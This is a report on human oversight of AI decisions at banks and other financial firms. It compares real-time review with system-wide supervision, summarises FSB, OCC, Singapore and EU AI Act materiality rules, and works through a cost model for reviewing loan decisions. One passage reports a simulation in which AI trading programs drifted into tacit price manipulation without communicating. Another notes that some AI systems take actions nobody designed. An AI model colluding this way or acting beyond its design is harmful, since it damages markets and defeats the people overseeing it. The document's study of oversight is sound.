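# Human Oversight of Material AI Decisions in Financial Institutions: Real-Time Review and System-Wide Supervision

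## Automated decisions in finance and the places where people can oversee them

Banks, insurers and trading firms use software to make decisions that employees once made one at a time, such as whether to grant a loan, block a card payment, settle an insurance claim or send an order to an exchange. Some of these programs follow rules that people wrote. Others are artificial intelligence (AI) models, which learn from past records to predict outcomes such as a missed repayment. Human oversight is what people in the institution do to keep these decisions sound, and it takes two main forms. In real-time review, a person approves, changes or rejects a single automated decision before it takes effect. In system-wide supervision, people approve, test, monitor and audit the system as a whole and can stop it, but they do not approve each decision.

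In real-time review, a person approves each decision before it takes effect, which adds wages and time to every case. System-wide supervision costs far less per decision, but supervisors mostly see totals and averages, which can hide a wrong decision about one customer. The choice between them usually starts with materiality. A decision, or a class of decisions, is material if an error would seriously harm a customer, the institution or the market. This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it, because some of the decisions that can do the most harm are also made the fastest, which leaves little time for a person to review them.

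### The path of a loan application

Suppose a customer applies online for a loan. The lender's software first gathers data from the application form (income, rent, loan amount), the customer's borrowing history from a credit bureau, and perhaps their current account transactions. A model then turns this data into a score that estimates how likely the customer is to fail to repay. Banks use both decision trees (chains of simple questions learned from data) and neural networks for this, according to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the Financial Stability Board, the international body that coordinates national financial authorities. Banks build some of these models themselves and buy others.

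To reach a decision, the lender compares the score with a cut-off and refuses anyone above it, so an applicant who scores 6% is refused if the cut-off is 5%. People set the cut-off by weighing the interest from good borrowers against the losses from bad ones, and raising it by one point may turn many refusals into approvals without any change to the model. A few more rules usually apply, such as an affordability check, before the software decides to grant the loan, refuse it, or grant a smaller sum. The lender then carries out the decision by paying the money or closing the file, and sends the customer a notice.

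*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This distinction is useful for oversight because a mistake can enter at any stage, and someone who checks only the model will miss mistakes made elsewhere. For example, the credit bureau's record may be out of date, the cut-off may be too strict, or the money may go to the wrong account.

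There are five points on this path where a person can stand:

- **Before launch.** A committee or a named executive can test the system on past applications and refuse to let it run.
- **At the single case.** A reviewer can take one application after the software has decided and before the lender acts. Nowhere else can a person correct an individual decision before the customer feels it.
- **Beside the running system.** Staff can watch approval rates, missed payments and complaints, and step in when the numbers drift.
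- **At the switch.** Someone can halt the system and send new applications to employees.
- **After the notice.** A customer can appeal, and a person then reconsiders the case.

### Faster decisions: card payments and trading orders

A loan decision allows for all five. Even a lender that advertises instant answers could hold doubtful applications for a day, and the delay would annoy most of those applicants rather than harm them.

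Card payments allow much less time for review. The answer has to come back within a second or two, and the fraud model gets only a fraction of that. The largest card networks carry hundreds of millions of payments a day. No employee can read a case in the time available, so a block takes effect before anyone reviews it. The bank then texts the customer to ask whether the payment was genuine, and analysts work through the alerts. A wrong block is unpleasant for the customer but usually short, while the money may be gone if a fraudulent payment is approved.

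Trading can be faster still. The computers of the quickest firms react to a price change in microseconds (millionths of a second), and stock markets handle billions of electronic messages a day. Once another party has taken the other side of an order, the trade normally stands, apart from the rare cases where an exchange cancels an obvious error. Nobody receives a notice in the sense that a borrower does, and an appeal would come too late to be of much use. Human judgement therefore has to go in beforehand, when people approve the trading strategy and set hard limits, meaning bounds such as a maximum order size that the software enforces without asking anyone. After that, people can watch and they can stop the machine. (Not every order is like this. A pension fund that sells a large holding over a week has plenty of time for a trader to look at it.)

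The choice between the two arrangements is therefore wide open for loans and nearly closed for fast trading.

### The Financial Stability Board's six forms of oversight

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) lists six common forms of human oversight in its June 2026 draft, which is not binding and presents them as options. The last column of the table shows whether each form requires a person to act on an individual decision before it takes effect.

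| Form | Meaning in the FSB's draft | The FSB's example | Counts here as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A person approves every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim | Real-time review |
| AI-in-the-loop | AI tools help people to monitor performance, and people stay in control | Staff respond to automated alerts | System-wide supervision |
| Human-on-the-loop | A person steps in periodically, or only where necessary | A chatbot answers routine questions and alerts staff when a customer seems frustrated | System-wide supervision |
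| Human-in-command | People decide how much autonomy the AI has, set its guardrails and manage its overall impact | AI agents, which plan and carry out chains of actions | System-wide supervision |
| Kill switch | People halt the AI or cut back what it may do | Disabling algorithmic trading | System-wide supervision |
| Contestability | Customers can appeal against an output and obtain redress | Appealing against a loan refusal on suspicion of bias | Neither; it is an appeal |

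Contestability is neither real-time review nor system-wide supervision, because a person reviews a single case after the decision has taken effect. Appeals still inform system-wide supervision, since a run of successful ones is evidence that something is wrong with the system.

Human-on-the-loop oversight is hard to classify because it can combine real-time review with system-wide supervision. The FSB gives a low confidence score as one reason for a person to step in. If a lender holds a low-confidence loan until an employee decides it, that loan receives real-time review, but the process that selected it is system-wide supervision. The FSB's definition of human-in-the-loop requires human approval of *all* decisions, so it does not cover a lender that reviews one application in twenty. In this report, real-time review covers any decision that a person settles before it takes effect, however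 few the institution selects.

Other writers use the same names differently. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) match three of these forms to levels of risk in *AI and Human Oversight*, a framework for health care, education and finance. Their example of human-in-command is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions about safety in a clinical trial. Under the FSB's definitions, that looks more like human-in-the-loop. They also reserve human-on-the-loop for low-risk systems, yet they name financial fraud detection as a suitable use, even though a blocked card can be a serious problem for someone stranded abroad. Their other reason for using human-on-the-loop there is better: it doesn't slow operations down.

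So the label on an oversight arrangement is a poor guide to its strength. It is safer to ask what the person can change and when. The FSB adds that every form of oversight requires people with enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene; otherwise, the oversight is nominal.

### Why the question is in dispute

Hardly anyone argues that automated lending or trading needs no human control. The argument is about where to put the effort.

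The first reason for real-time review is to protect individual customers. A lender whose software is right 98% of the time may be doing well overall, but that does not help a customer the software wrongly refused. A reviewer can also find out facts missing from the data, for example that a gap in someone's income was parental leave. The FSB considers human approval appropriate where accuracy matters more than speed. In its final guidance of October 2026, it goes further on AI agents and asks firms to set triggers for human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026).

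But review is slow, and the reviewer may not do it well. Kandikatla and Radeljić generally favour human involvement but concede that it causes delay. They also cite a warning from medical research about the "moral crumple zone", where the human in the loop takes the blame for a failure that began inside an opaque machine. The scholar Ben Green, whom they quote, went further in 2022, arguing that people are unable to perform the oversight that policies require of them, so rules requiring it mainly lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms. He suggested "a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight as the central mechanism". Green was writing about governments' use of algorithms, and how far his argument applies to banks depends on whether their reviewers do any better.

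Some of the industry has reached a similar view. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a conclusion from a global survey of regulators, firms and vendors that "traditional manual oversight" doesn't suit AI in finance. The reasoning given is that errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated, and may also spread. Firms and vendors would save money if manual review went away, so their support for this conclusion deserves some caution, though the reasoning could still be right.

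Some harms could not be caught by any reviewer of single cases, however skilled. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents could amplify market swings and liquidity pressures when many of them respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), describes a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs traded with one another. The programs could drift into manipulating prices without communicating, just by repeatedly responding to each other's moves. Each order in such a market might look sensible to the person approving it.

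Much of the dispute is about two questions of fact: how many of the machine's errors reviewers catch, and whether an institution can tell in advance which decisions carry most of the harm. If reviewers catch most errors and the harm is concentrated in a small, recognisable class of decisions, review is worth the cost for that class. If they approve nearly everything, review costs money but prevents few errors.

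### How far institutions have automated

The most recent official figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey of banks, insurers, investment firms and others that it conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates firms' conduct. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators caution that the respondents and the scope of the survey changed between rounds.

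A smaller group of 105 firms answered detailed questions about AI agents, and 80% of them have deployed some. Most of these agents don't have much freedom:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

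Two per cent of 105 firms is about two. DIGIT reports that no more than 9% expect to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 凤凰网. This presumably refers to newer AI systems that choose what to buy and sell, because the FSB counts algorithmic and high-frequency trading among the current uses of AI in capital markets.

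The 2% figure covers only agents, so it does not measure the share of financial decisions that software makes alone. A model that scores loan applications and refuses those above a cut-off need not be an agent. The previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), came closer because it covered all kinds of AI use cases. In it, 55% of use cases involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, and 2% of all use cases were fully autonomous. But these percentages count systems, and one system may decide a dozen cases a day or a million. Neither survey measures how many decisions take effect without a person seeing them.

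The 2026 answers also suggest gaps in system-wide supervision. Among the firms that completed the full survey, 94% have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but DIGIT reports that only around half carry out ongoing monitoring and only around half review their systems periodically. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms class as highly material. According to 凤凰网, just 24% of firms claim a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances. All these figures are self-reported, so the true position may well be worse.

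### The example lender

This report compares the arrangements in euros using a hypothetical lender, whose invented figures stay the same throughout. The lender decides 20,000 loan applications a day, and its software has a 2% error rate for both small and large loans.

| | Small loans | Large loans |
|---|---|---|
| Applications a day | 19,000 | 1,000 |
| Harm from one wrong decision | €300 | €6,000 |
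| Wrong decisions a day | 380 | 20 |
| Harm a day if nobody corrects them | €114,000 | €120,000 |

The 20 wrong decisions on large loans do slightly more harm than the 380 on small ones. A reviewer at this lender handles 40 cases a day at €8 each, for a daily cost of €320.

A lender can make a wrong decision by lending to someone who will not repay or by refusing someone who would have. Real lenders could not fill in this table completely, because they discover bad loans months later, when the payments stop, and rarely discover wrong refusals, since a customer who is refused a loan has no chance to repay it.

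## Which decisions count as material

The example lender can classify a whole use case as material, such as all credit approvals, or set conditions for individual decisions, such as loans above a certain sum. Regulators mostly write about use cases, but a lender that wants a reviewer to see only some applications also needs conditions for individual decisions.

### Use cases and single decisions

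To classify by use case, the lender lists its AI systems and decides which are material. Every decision by a material system then counts as material, however small the loan. If credit approval is classed as material, so are the decisions on all 20,000 daily applications, including the 400 wrong ones that account for the full €234,000 of harm. But the lender would need 500 reviewers to review every material decision in real time.

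This method misses errors that begin outside the listed use. Suppose a separate program reads applicants' payslips and passes the income figure to the scoring model. The lender may have classified that program as document handling, which sounds harmless. If the program drops a zero from someone's salary, the lender refuses a good borrower even though the credit model worked as intended.

A use case can also be too broad, as when "credit approval" covers both a €500 overdraft and a mortgage. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics, calls this under-classification and gives the example of credit ratings in the early 2000s. For a time, investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low-risk, whether it was a solid company's debt or a slice of a security built from riskier slices of other securities.

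Conditions on single decisions avoid that problem. Loan size is the easiest condition to apply. If the lender counts only large loans as material, it covers 5% of its applications and 5% of its errors, but 51% of the harm. The Financial Stability Board similarly suggests that one or two people should approve AI agents' financial transactions above a set value. But the lender's other 380 errors still go through. A loan can also be split to stay under a fixed threshold. If the threshold is €10,000, two €9,000 loans to the same customer both fall below it unless the lender adds them together. Loan size also measures the lender's potential loss better than the customer's, since a customer who is refused a €600 loan might have needed it for rent.

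Another condition is low confidence. A lender with a cut-off of 5% might hold applications that score between 4% and 6% for review, because a small mistake in the data could change the result. This rule misses mistakes that move a score far from the cut-off. If the credit bureau has merged the records of two people with the same name, the one who always paid on time may score 30% and be refused without review.

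The lender could also hold applications from vulnerable customers, such as people who are seriously ill, recently bereaved or already in debt, because the same error hurts them more. These customers are hard to identify. The lender can act on what they have told it, but many don't disclose their circumstances.

The lender could review any application that meets at least one of these conditions. It would still not review a small loan with a confident score from a customer who has disclosed nothing, which probably describes most of the 380. Conditions of this kind can therefore determine which applications a reviewer sees, but they are a poor guide to how carefully the lender should test and monitor the system. To decide that, it still has to classify the use case.

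### The criteria in the OCC framework

On 4 November 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees large national banks, published a set of criteria in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its bank examiners. "Super intelligence" here means AI, a change of name that follows a recent executive order. The framework is mainly about AI agents and generative AI, which produces text and other content.

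A bank may assess each use before deploying the system and again when something material changes, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The left column below lists the factors in the firm's summary, and the questions in the right column apply them to the example lender.

| Factor | A question for the example lender |
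|---|---|
| Decision consequence | What happens if the decision is wrong? |
| Reversibility | Can the lender undo it, and how soon? |
| Customer and financial impact | How much money is at stake, and for whom? |
| Autonomy | Does the software refuse applicants itself or advise an employee? |
| Data sensitivity | Does it read account transactions that could reveal an illness? |
| Explainability | Can staff tell why an applicant got a certain score? |
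| Provenance | Where did the model and its data come from? |
| Permission scope | Can the system only read files, or can it also pay out money? |
| Interdependencies | Which other systems rely on its output? |

These factors can support different conclusions about whether a decision is material. A lender can reverse a wrong refusal the next day, but by then the applicant may have lost the flat they wanted to buy. Money lent to a fraudster is usually never recovered. Autonomy and permission scope are poor guides to how serious an error is, but they determine how far it can spread before a person sees it. For this reason, the institution would also need to examine the interdependencies of the payslip program in the earlier example.

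The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Under this method, a bank may classify a use by its potential consequences, the "transfer of agency" (how much power to act the bank hands over) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could pose a greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts.

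If the drafting tool writes in a memo that an applicant earns €80,000 when the true figure is €30,000, the error has no effect until an employee reads the memo and acts on it, so someone may notice it first. The agent, which need not be sophisticated, follows a rule to pay out a loan whenever the file is marked complete. If a faulty update marks 200 unfinished files as complete, the agent sends 200 payments and the lender finds out afterwards.

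The comparison holds only if employees read the drafts. If they paste the memo into the credit file unread, the tool is effectively making the decisions. Sophistication also matters. The FSB counts complexity among the sources of risk and notes that some AI systems have proved capable of actions that nobody designed or expected them to perform. The OCC's factors include explainability, which tends to get worse as models become more complex. The OCC's principle is therefore most convincing as a warning against judging a system by its sophistication alone.

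Human oversight is an awkward criterion for materiality because it can make the reasoning circular. Suppose a lender puts a system in a lower tier because a reviewer checks every large loan. If lower tiers need less oversight, the lender can then remove the reviewer, even though the reviewer was the reason for the low tier. The FSB's draft separates inherent risk, which exists before any safeguards, from residual risk, which remains after them. A lender can avoid the circularity by using inherent risk to decide whether it needs a reviewer and residual risk to judge whether the reviewer is enough.

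The framework does not bind banks. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that it tells examiners to adapt their inspections to the materiality of each use, and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Its wording is also permissive, in that a bank's controls "could" become more intense as the potential consequences grow. The framework may still influence banks in practice. Banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), and a bank that knows what examiners will ask has good reason to prepare.

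Many smaller American banks answer mainly to state agencies. These agencies oversee about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published its own AI questions and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

### How other financial regulators judge materiality

The FSB's draft defines materiality more narrowly than the OCC's factors would suggest. It bases the materiality of a use on its importance to the institution's viability, critical operations and ability to meet legal obligations, including those to customers. It treats risk separately, as a matter of which features of the system can cause harm, such as its autonomy or its access to sensitive data. An AI agent with a trivial task may be able to read many customer records, and it could do serious damage if it strayed outside its instructions. A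 lender that considered only the importance of the task would pay that agent little attention, although its actions are material when judged by the harm an error could do.

The FSB also expects institutions to repeat the assessment at regular intervals and when they decide to extend a system to critical operations. Firms often start with AI in minor roles and expand its use as they gain confidence, so a system's original classification can become outdated. For example, a chatbot that explains loan products this year may be taking applications next year.

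The main American text on conventional models, such as credit scores, is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. According to a summary by the consultancy iason, materiality in the guidance combines exposure, meaning the model's impact on the business, with purpose, meaning what the bank uses the model for. The example lender's scoring model would be highly material while it decides 20,000 applications a day, but much less material if an analyst used it only to forecast next year's demand for loans.

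Exposure in this sense is only the bank's own, so a bank that looked at nothing else would underrate wrong refusals. A wrong refusal loses the example lender some interest but may harm the applicant far more. The guidance is also a weak constraint because, according to the Federal Reserve, it sets no enforceable standards and a bank will not face criticism for departing from it.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its final guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, and they apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on oversight and risk-management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the controls over each system's life cycle follow a year later. The November 2025 draft had proposed a single 12-month transition period.

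Under that draft, institutions would identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and assess the materiality of each use, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore*. The authority proposed to judge materiality by impact, complexity and reliance (how far the institution depends on the AI). Complexity counts directly in the Singapore draft, whereas the OCC plays down technical sophistication. An institution with material exposure to AI risk overall would also need a dedicated oversight group drawn from several departments.

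The Bank of Thailand's 2025 policy on AI risk is more concrete, naming credit approval, account opening and transfers. The list leaves banks less room to argue about which decisions are important, but those decisions still differ a lot in how a person could oversee them. Someone wrongly refused an account may have nowhere to receive wages, and an account wrongly opened may serve a fraudster, but the bank can usually take a day to decide. Transfers often clear within seconds, so they leave as little time for review as card payments do.

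### The EU's high-risk class

The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, also uses a list. Its high-risk class includes AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, and systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance. The sum involved doesn't matter. A system that scores applicants for €200 consumer loans is on the list, but one that assesses a €20 million loan to a company is not, because the credit entry covers only individuals. That entry also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the list doesn't include car insurance or trading algorithms.

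The high-risk class is meant to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, not balance sheets, which is why these choices look odd to a bank. A bank that used the list as its only test of materiality would miss some of the decisions most likely to ruin it.

Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it.

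Article 14 does not require a person to approve each credit decision. It requires human confirmation of individual results, generally by two people, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. A lender could probably comply through real-time review, system-wide supervision or a mixture, provided its staff have real power to override and stop the software.

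The duties for high-risk systems should have applied from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. (Other high-risk systems, those built into regulated products, have until August 2028.)

### Small errors that add up

A lender that assesses materiality only one decision at a time can overlook a large total. If the example lender treats only large loans as material, it leaves out errors on small loans that cost €114,000 a day, or 49% of the harm. This cost can also grow without anyone noticing. If the error rate on small loans rose from 2% to 3%, the lender would make 570 errors a day that it did not count as material, and they would cost €171,000, compared with €120,000 for errors on large loans.

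Small errors may also affect the same group of people. Suppose most of the 380 are refusals of people who recently moved from abroad and have no credit bureau record. Each refusal looks defensible on its own, but together they may amount to unlawful discrimination. Similarly, the Systemic Risk Centre argues that across whole markets, subtle errors are the most likely to persist and can build up until they affect systemic risk.

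The natural response is to judge the class of decisions by its total harm. The OCC's framework allows for this because, according to Morrison Foerster, operating volume is among the factors that may determine how closely people are involved. Judged by total harm, the example lender's small loans are material as a class.

That doesn't mean a person should approve each of them. With an error rate of 2% for both kinds of loan, a reviewer has to read 50 applications on average to find one error. An error causes €6,000 of harm on a large loan and €300 on a small one. The expected harm per small application is therefore €6, less than the €8 a review costs. For small loans, it is better to look for shared causes. If half of the 380 errors came from one faulty data feed, repairing it would save €57,000 a day.

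Adding the harms together may also be inappropriate. When a lender wrongly grants loans, it bears all the losses itself, so their sum is the right measure. Wrong refusals hurt different people, and twenty applicants who each lose €6,000 may be in much deeper trouble than 380 who each lose €300, although the two totals are nearly equal. This is a good reason to use both the total and a threshold for single decisions.

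When a lender judges materiality by totals, almost any busy system looks important because its small harms add up. An institution that calls everything material can no longer use materiality to decide where to direct its effort. So the lender also needs a threshold for the daily total, high enough to exclude some systems.

### Classifying a use downward

The institution that applies the test usually has a stake in the result. If the example lender puts a system in a lower class, it can spend less on reviewers and testing and launch the system sooner. Without lying, it could describe the software as advice to an employee, who in fact accepts nearly everything, or divide one system into several parts that each look minor. It could also raise a threshold. If half of the 1,000 large loans then fall below it, along with half of the errors, the harm outside the material class rises from €114,000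 to €174,000 a day, although the software has not changed.

A lighter regime for low-risk uses gives banks one more reason to describe a system as low-risk. Campbell (2026) reports in *Bowman* that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve official in charge of bank regulation, argued for such a regime in July 2026. The idea is reasonable, since there is little point in examining a tool that summarises meetings as closely as one that grants mortgages.

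One safeguard is to have someone outside the team that wants to launch the system decide its class. Another is a fixed list in law, such as the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, which includes credit scoring. The Act exempts listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, for example because they carry out a narrow preparatory task, but the developer has to document its reasons. Systems that profile people don't qualify for the exemption, and credit scoring almost always involves profiling, so a European lender can rarely argue that its system is too unimportant to be high-risk. An EU court ruling on credit scores has also made it harder for lenders to rely on an employee's merely formal decision.

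When institutions classify their own systems, the reliability of the classifications depends largely on whether examiners challenge them. US examiners may now be less likely to do so. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that in August 2026 the two agencies adopted standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. A doubtful classification is a matter of process and documentation until it leads to a loss, so examiners could find it harder to object in time, although spending less time on paperwork may help them find more of the serious problems. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the new limits, warning that they could obstruct the oversight of AI-enabled risks.

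An institution can also check its classifications against results. The example lender could investigate a random sample of small loans each month and compare the harm it finds with the harm it assumed. If the average error cost €900 instead of €300, the daily total would be €342,000 and the low classification would be wrong. The check works better for bad loans than for wrong refusals, which lenders rarely discover.

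## How real-time review works and why it is limited to material decisions

Suppose the example lender classes its 1,000 daily large loans as material and wants a person to decide each one before any money moves. The software can no longer release payment as soon as it has scored an application. A trigger has to flag the application, the lender has to hold it, and a reviewer needs a case file to decide from. The lender then releases the result and keeps a record. A fault at any of these steps can leave the lender paying for review with little benefit.

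### From trigger to record

A software rule, such as "hold any application above €10,000", triggers the review. It must do so before the lender commits itself. If the software emails an approval at noon and flags the loan that evening, the reviewer can change the decision only by breaking a promise to the customer. Timing is harder with AI agents, because they take many steps before the one that looks important. If the payment triggers the review, the agent has already chosen which documents to read.

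During the hold, the application waits in a queue. The example lender needs 25 reviewers for 1,000 cases a day, with no slack. If three are ill, the other 22 can review only 880, and the backlog grows by 120 cases a day. After ten working days it reaches 1,200, more than a full day's work for the whole team. The lender also has to decide what happens to a case that nobody has opened. If the software approves it automatically after 24 hours, cases go unreviewed when the team is most short-staffed, but if the software refuses it, applicants lose loans because reviewers were ill.

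How much a reviewer can find out depends on the case file. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a research prototype, built from the records of an American online lender, that leaves every final decision to a person. Its fairly full case file contains an estimated probability of default, the application features that raised or lowered the estimate, the relevant passages of the lending policy and figures on the wider loan portfolio. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) would add the evidence behind each figure, including an image of the place on the page where the software read it. In the earlier example of a program that drops a zero from a salary, that image would give a reviewer a good chance of spotting the mistake, whereas a reviewer with only the score and the extracted income would think the model had rightly refused a low-income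 applicant.

The reviewer then confirms the decision, corrects it or passes it to someone more senior. Kandikatla and Radeljić stress that the reviewer needs authority, meaning the independence to question and challenge what the AI produces. An institution can remove that authority without forbidding overrides. It might require a written justification and a manager's signature to disagree with the AI but only one click to agree, or it might tie bonuses to the number of cases closed. It might also require the sales manager's consent to refuse a loan, which limits the reviewer to giving advice.

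The release step can undo the review. If the reviewer cuts a loan from €40,000 to €25,000 but the payment program still reads the original file, the customer still receives €40,000.

Lonkar asks for the record to include the reviewer's action, the time, a reason code and any later correction. The lender can then distinguish errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, and correct decisions the reviewer changed for the worse. Devin, in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation*, goes further and asks institutions to show why relying on the AI's output was justified at the moment of decision. An entry with only "approved" and a name looks the same whether the reviewer studied the file or just clicked, and the lender cannot use it to judge whether the review was worth its cost.

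### What one review is worth

A review does good when the machine is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. It does harm when the machine is right and the reviewer overturns it. Five quantities determine the balance:

- *L* is the harm of a wrong decision.
- *p* is the machine's error rate.
- *q* is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer corrects.
- *r* is the share of the machine's right decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns.
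- *c* is the cost of the review.

The machine is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches a share q of those errors, so a review avoids Lpq of harm on average. The machine is right with probability 1 − p, and the reviewer spoils a share r of those decisions, which causes L(1 − p)r of new harm. Subtract the new harm and the cost, and the value of one review is:

V = L[pq − (1 − p)r] − c

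Lonkar derives an equivalent rule: review is better than automatic acceptance only when the machine's chance of error exceeds the sum of c/L and the chance that an error remains after review. The version above splits the remaining errors into those the reviewer missed and those the reviewer introduced, because a lender would deal with them differently.

Suppose the example lender's reviewers correct half of the machine's errors (q = 50%) and wrongly overturn one right decision in 500 (r = 0.2%). The bracket is then 0.00804 for both kinds of loan. For a large loan, with €6,000 at stake, a review is worth €48.24 before its €8 cost and €40.24 after it. For a small loan, with €300 at stake, a review loses €5.59 after the same cost.

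| Per day | All small loans | All large loans |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers needed | 475 | 25 |
| Machine errors corrected | 190 | 10 |
| Right decisions overturned | about 37 | about 2 |
| Harm avoided | €57,000 | €60,000 |
| New harm | €11,172 | €11,760 |
| Cost of review | €152,000 | €8,000 |
| Net value | −€106,172 | +€40,240 |

If the lender reviews every application, it needs 500 reviewers and loses about €65,900 a day compared with no review. If it reviews only the large loans, it gains about €40,200 a day. Better reviewers would not make reviewing small loans worthwhile, since even a perfect review costs more than the €6 of expected harm per application.

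Review breaks even when a wrong decision does about €995 of harm. The lender can use this figure to set a materiality threshold for single decisions without relying on anyone's feeling about which loans are important. The threshold applies to the harm a wrong decision would do, not to the size of the loan.

### How easily the gain disappears

The €40.24 gain per review depends heavily on r, the share of right decisions that reviewers overturn. Among 1,000 large loans the machine gets 20 wrong and 980 right, so reviewers have 49 times as many chances to spoil a good decision as to correct a bad one. If r rises from 0.2% to 1%, they overturn nearly ten right decisions a day, which almost cancels the benefit of the ten errors they correct, and each review loses €6.80. If r stays at 0.2% but q, the share of wrong decisions they correct, falls to 10%, each review loses €7.76. With the other figures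 unchanged, reviewing large loans loses money when q is below about 16% or r is above about 0.9%.

A capable reviewer can fail this test. Suppose a reviewer decides each large loan independently of the machine and is right 95% of the time. That reviewer corrects 95% of the machine's errors but also overturns 5% of its correct decisions, and each review loses €188. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) proves that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the machine on those cases. When the machine is right 98% of the time, reviewers should overturn it only on clear evidence, such as a document that contradicts the file.

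The lender also needs a lot of checked cases to know which side of the line it is on. By a formula in Lonkar's framework, it could be 95% confident that r was below 0.9% only after about 340 independent cases in which the machine was known to be right and the reviewer overturned none of them. A single wrong override would push the number up. (What researchers have measured for q and r comes in the next section.)

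The 2% error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Tiwari's model misclassified about 35% of the loans in its test year, but many borrowers default because they later lose a job or fall ill, which no reviewer could have seen in the file. Using 35% for p would make almost any review look profitable, but an institution that counts these defaults as errors in p must also count them in q, which sharply lowers the share of errors corrected.

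### Passing uncertain cases to people

So far every application has had the same 2% chance of being wrong. In practice errors cluster, and a lender that knows where can send its reviewers there. Solving the formula for p gives the chance of error at which a review starts to pay:

p > (c/L + r) / (q + r)

For the example lender, review is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds about 0.7% for a large loan or 5.7% for a small one, so even slight doubt justifies reviewing a large loan. Suppose the software can divide the 1,000 large loans into 500 confident decisions, of which 0.3% are wrong, and 500 doubtful ones, of which 3.7% are wrong. Reviewing only the doubtful ones gains about €45,700 a day, which is more than reviewing all 1,000 would gain, and takes half the staff. If the lender could also find 1,000 small loans with a 10% error rate, reviewing those would gain about €6,500 a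 day.

The idea goes back to the "reject option" that C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. A program declines to answer when its chance of being wrong exceeds the cost of declining divided by the cost of an error. If reviewers were perfect, the threshold for a large loan would be €8/€6,000, or 0.13%. The example lender's threshold is 0.7%, about five times as high, because its reviewers miss some errors and introduce others.

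Many fraud systems use two thresholds. The software approves payments with low scores and blocks those with high scores, and analysts review the band in between. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) explains where that band should lie. If reviewers are perfect and both kinds of error cost the same, review is most valuable at a score of 0.5, where fraud is as likely as not. When a missed fraud costs more than a wrong block, the band should move towards lower scores.

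Newer methods, known as learning to defer, also estimate how well the person would do. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes a rule that hands a case to the expert only when the uncertainty favours the expert. A reviewer can ring the employer about a blurred payslip, but can only guess whether an applicant will still have a job in two years, so the second kind of case may as well stay with the software.

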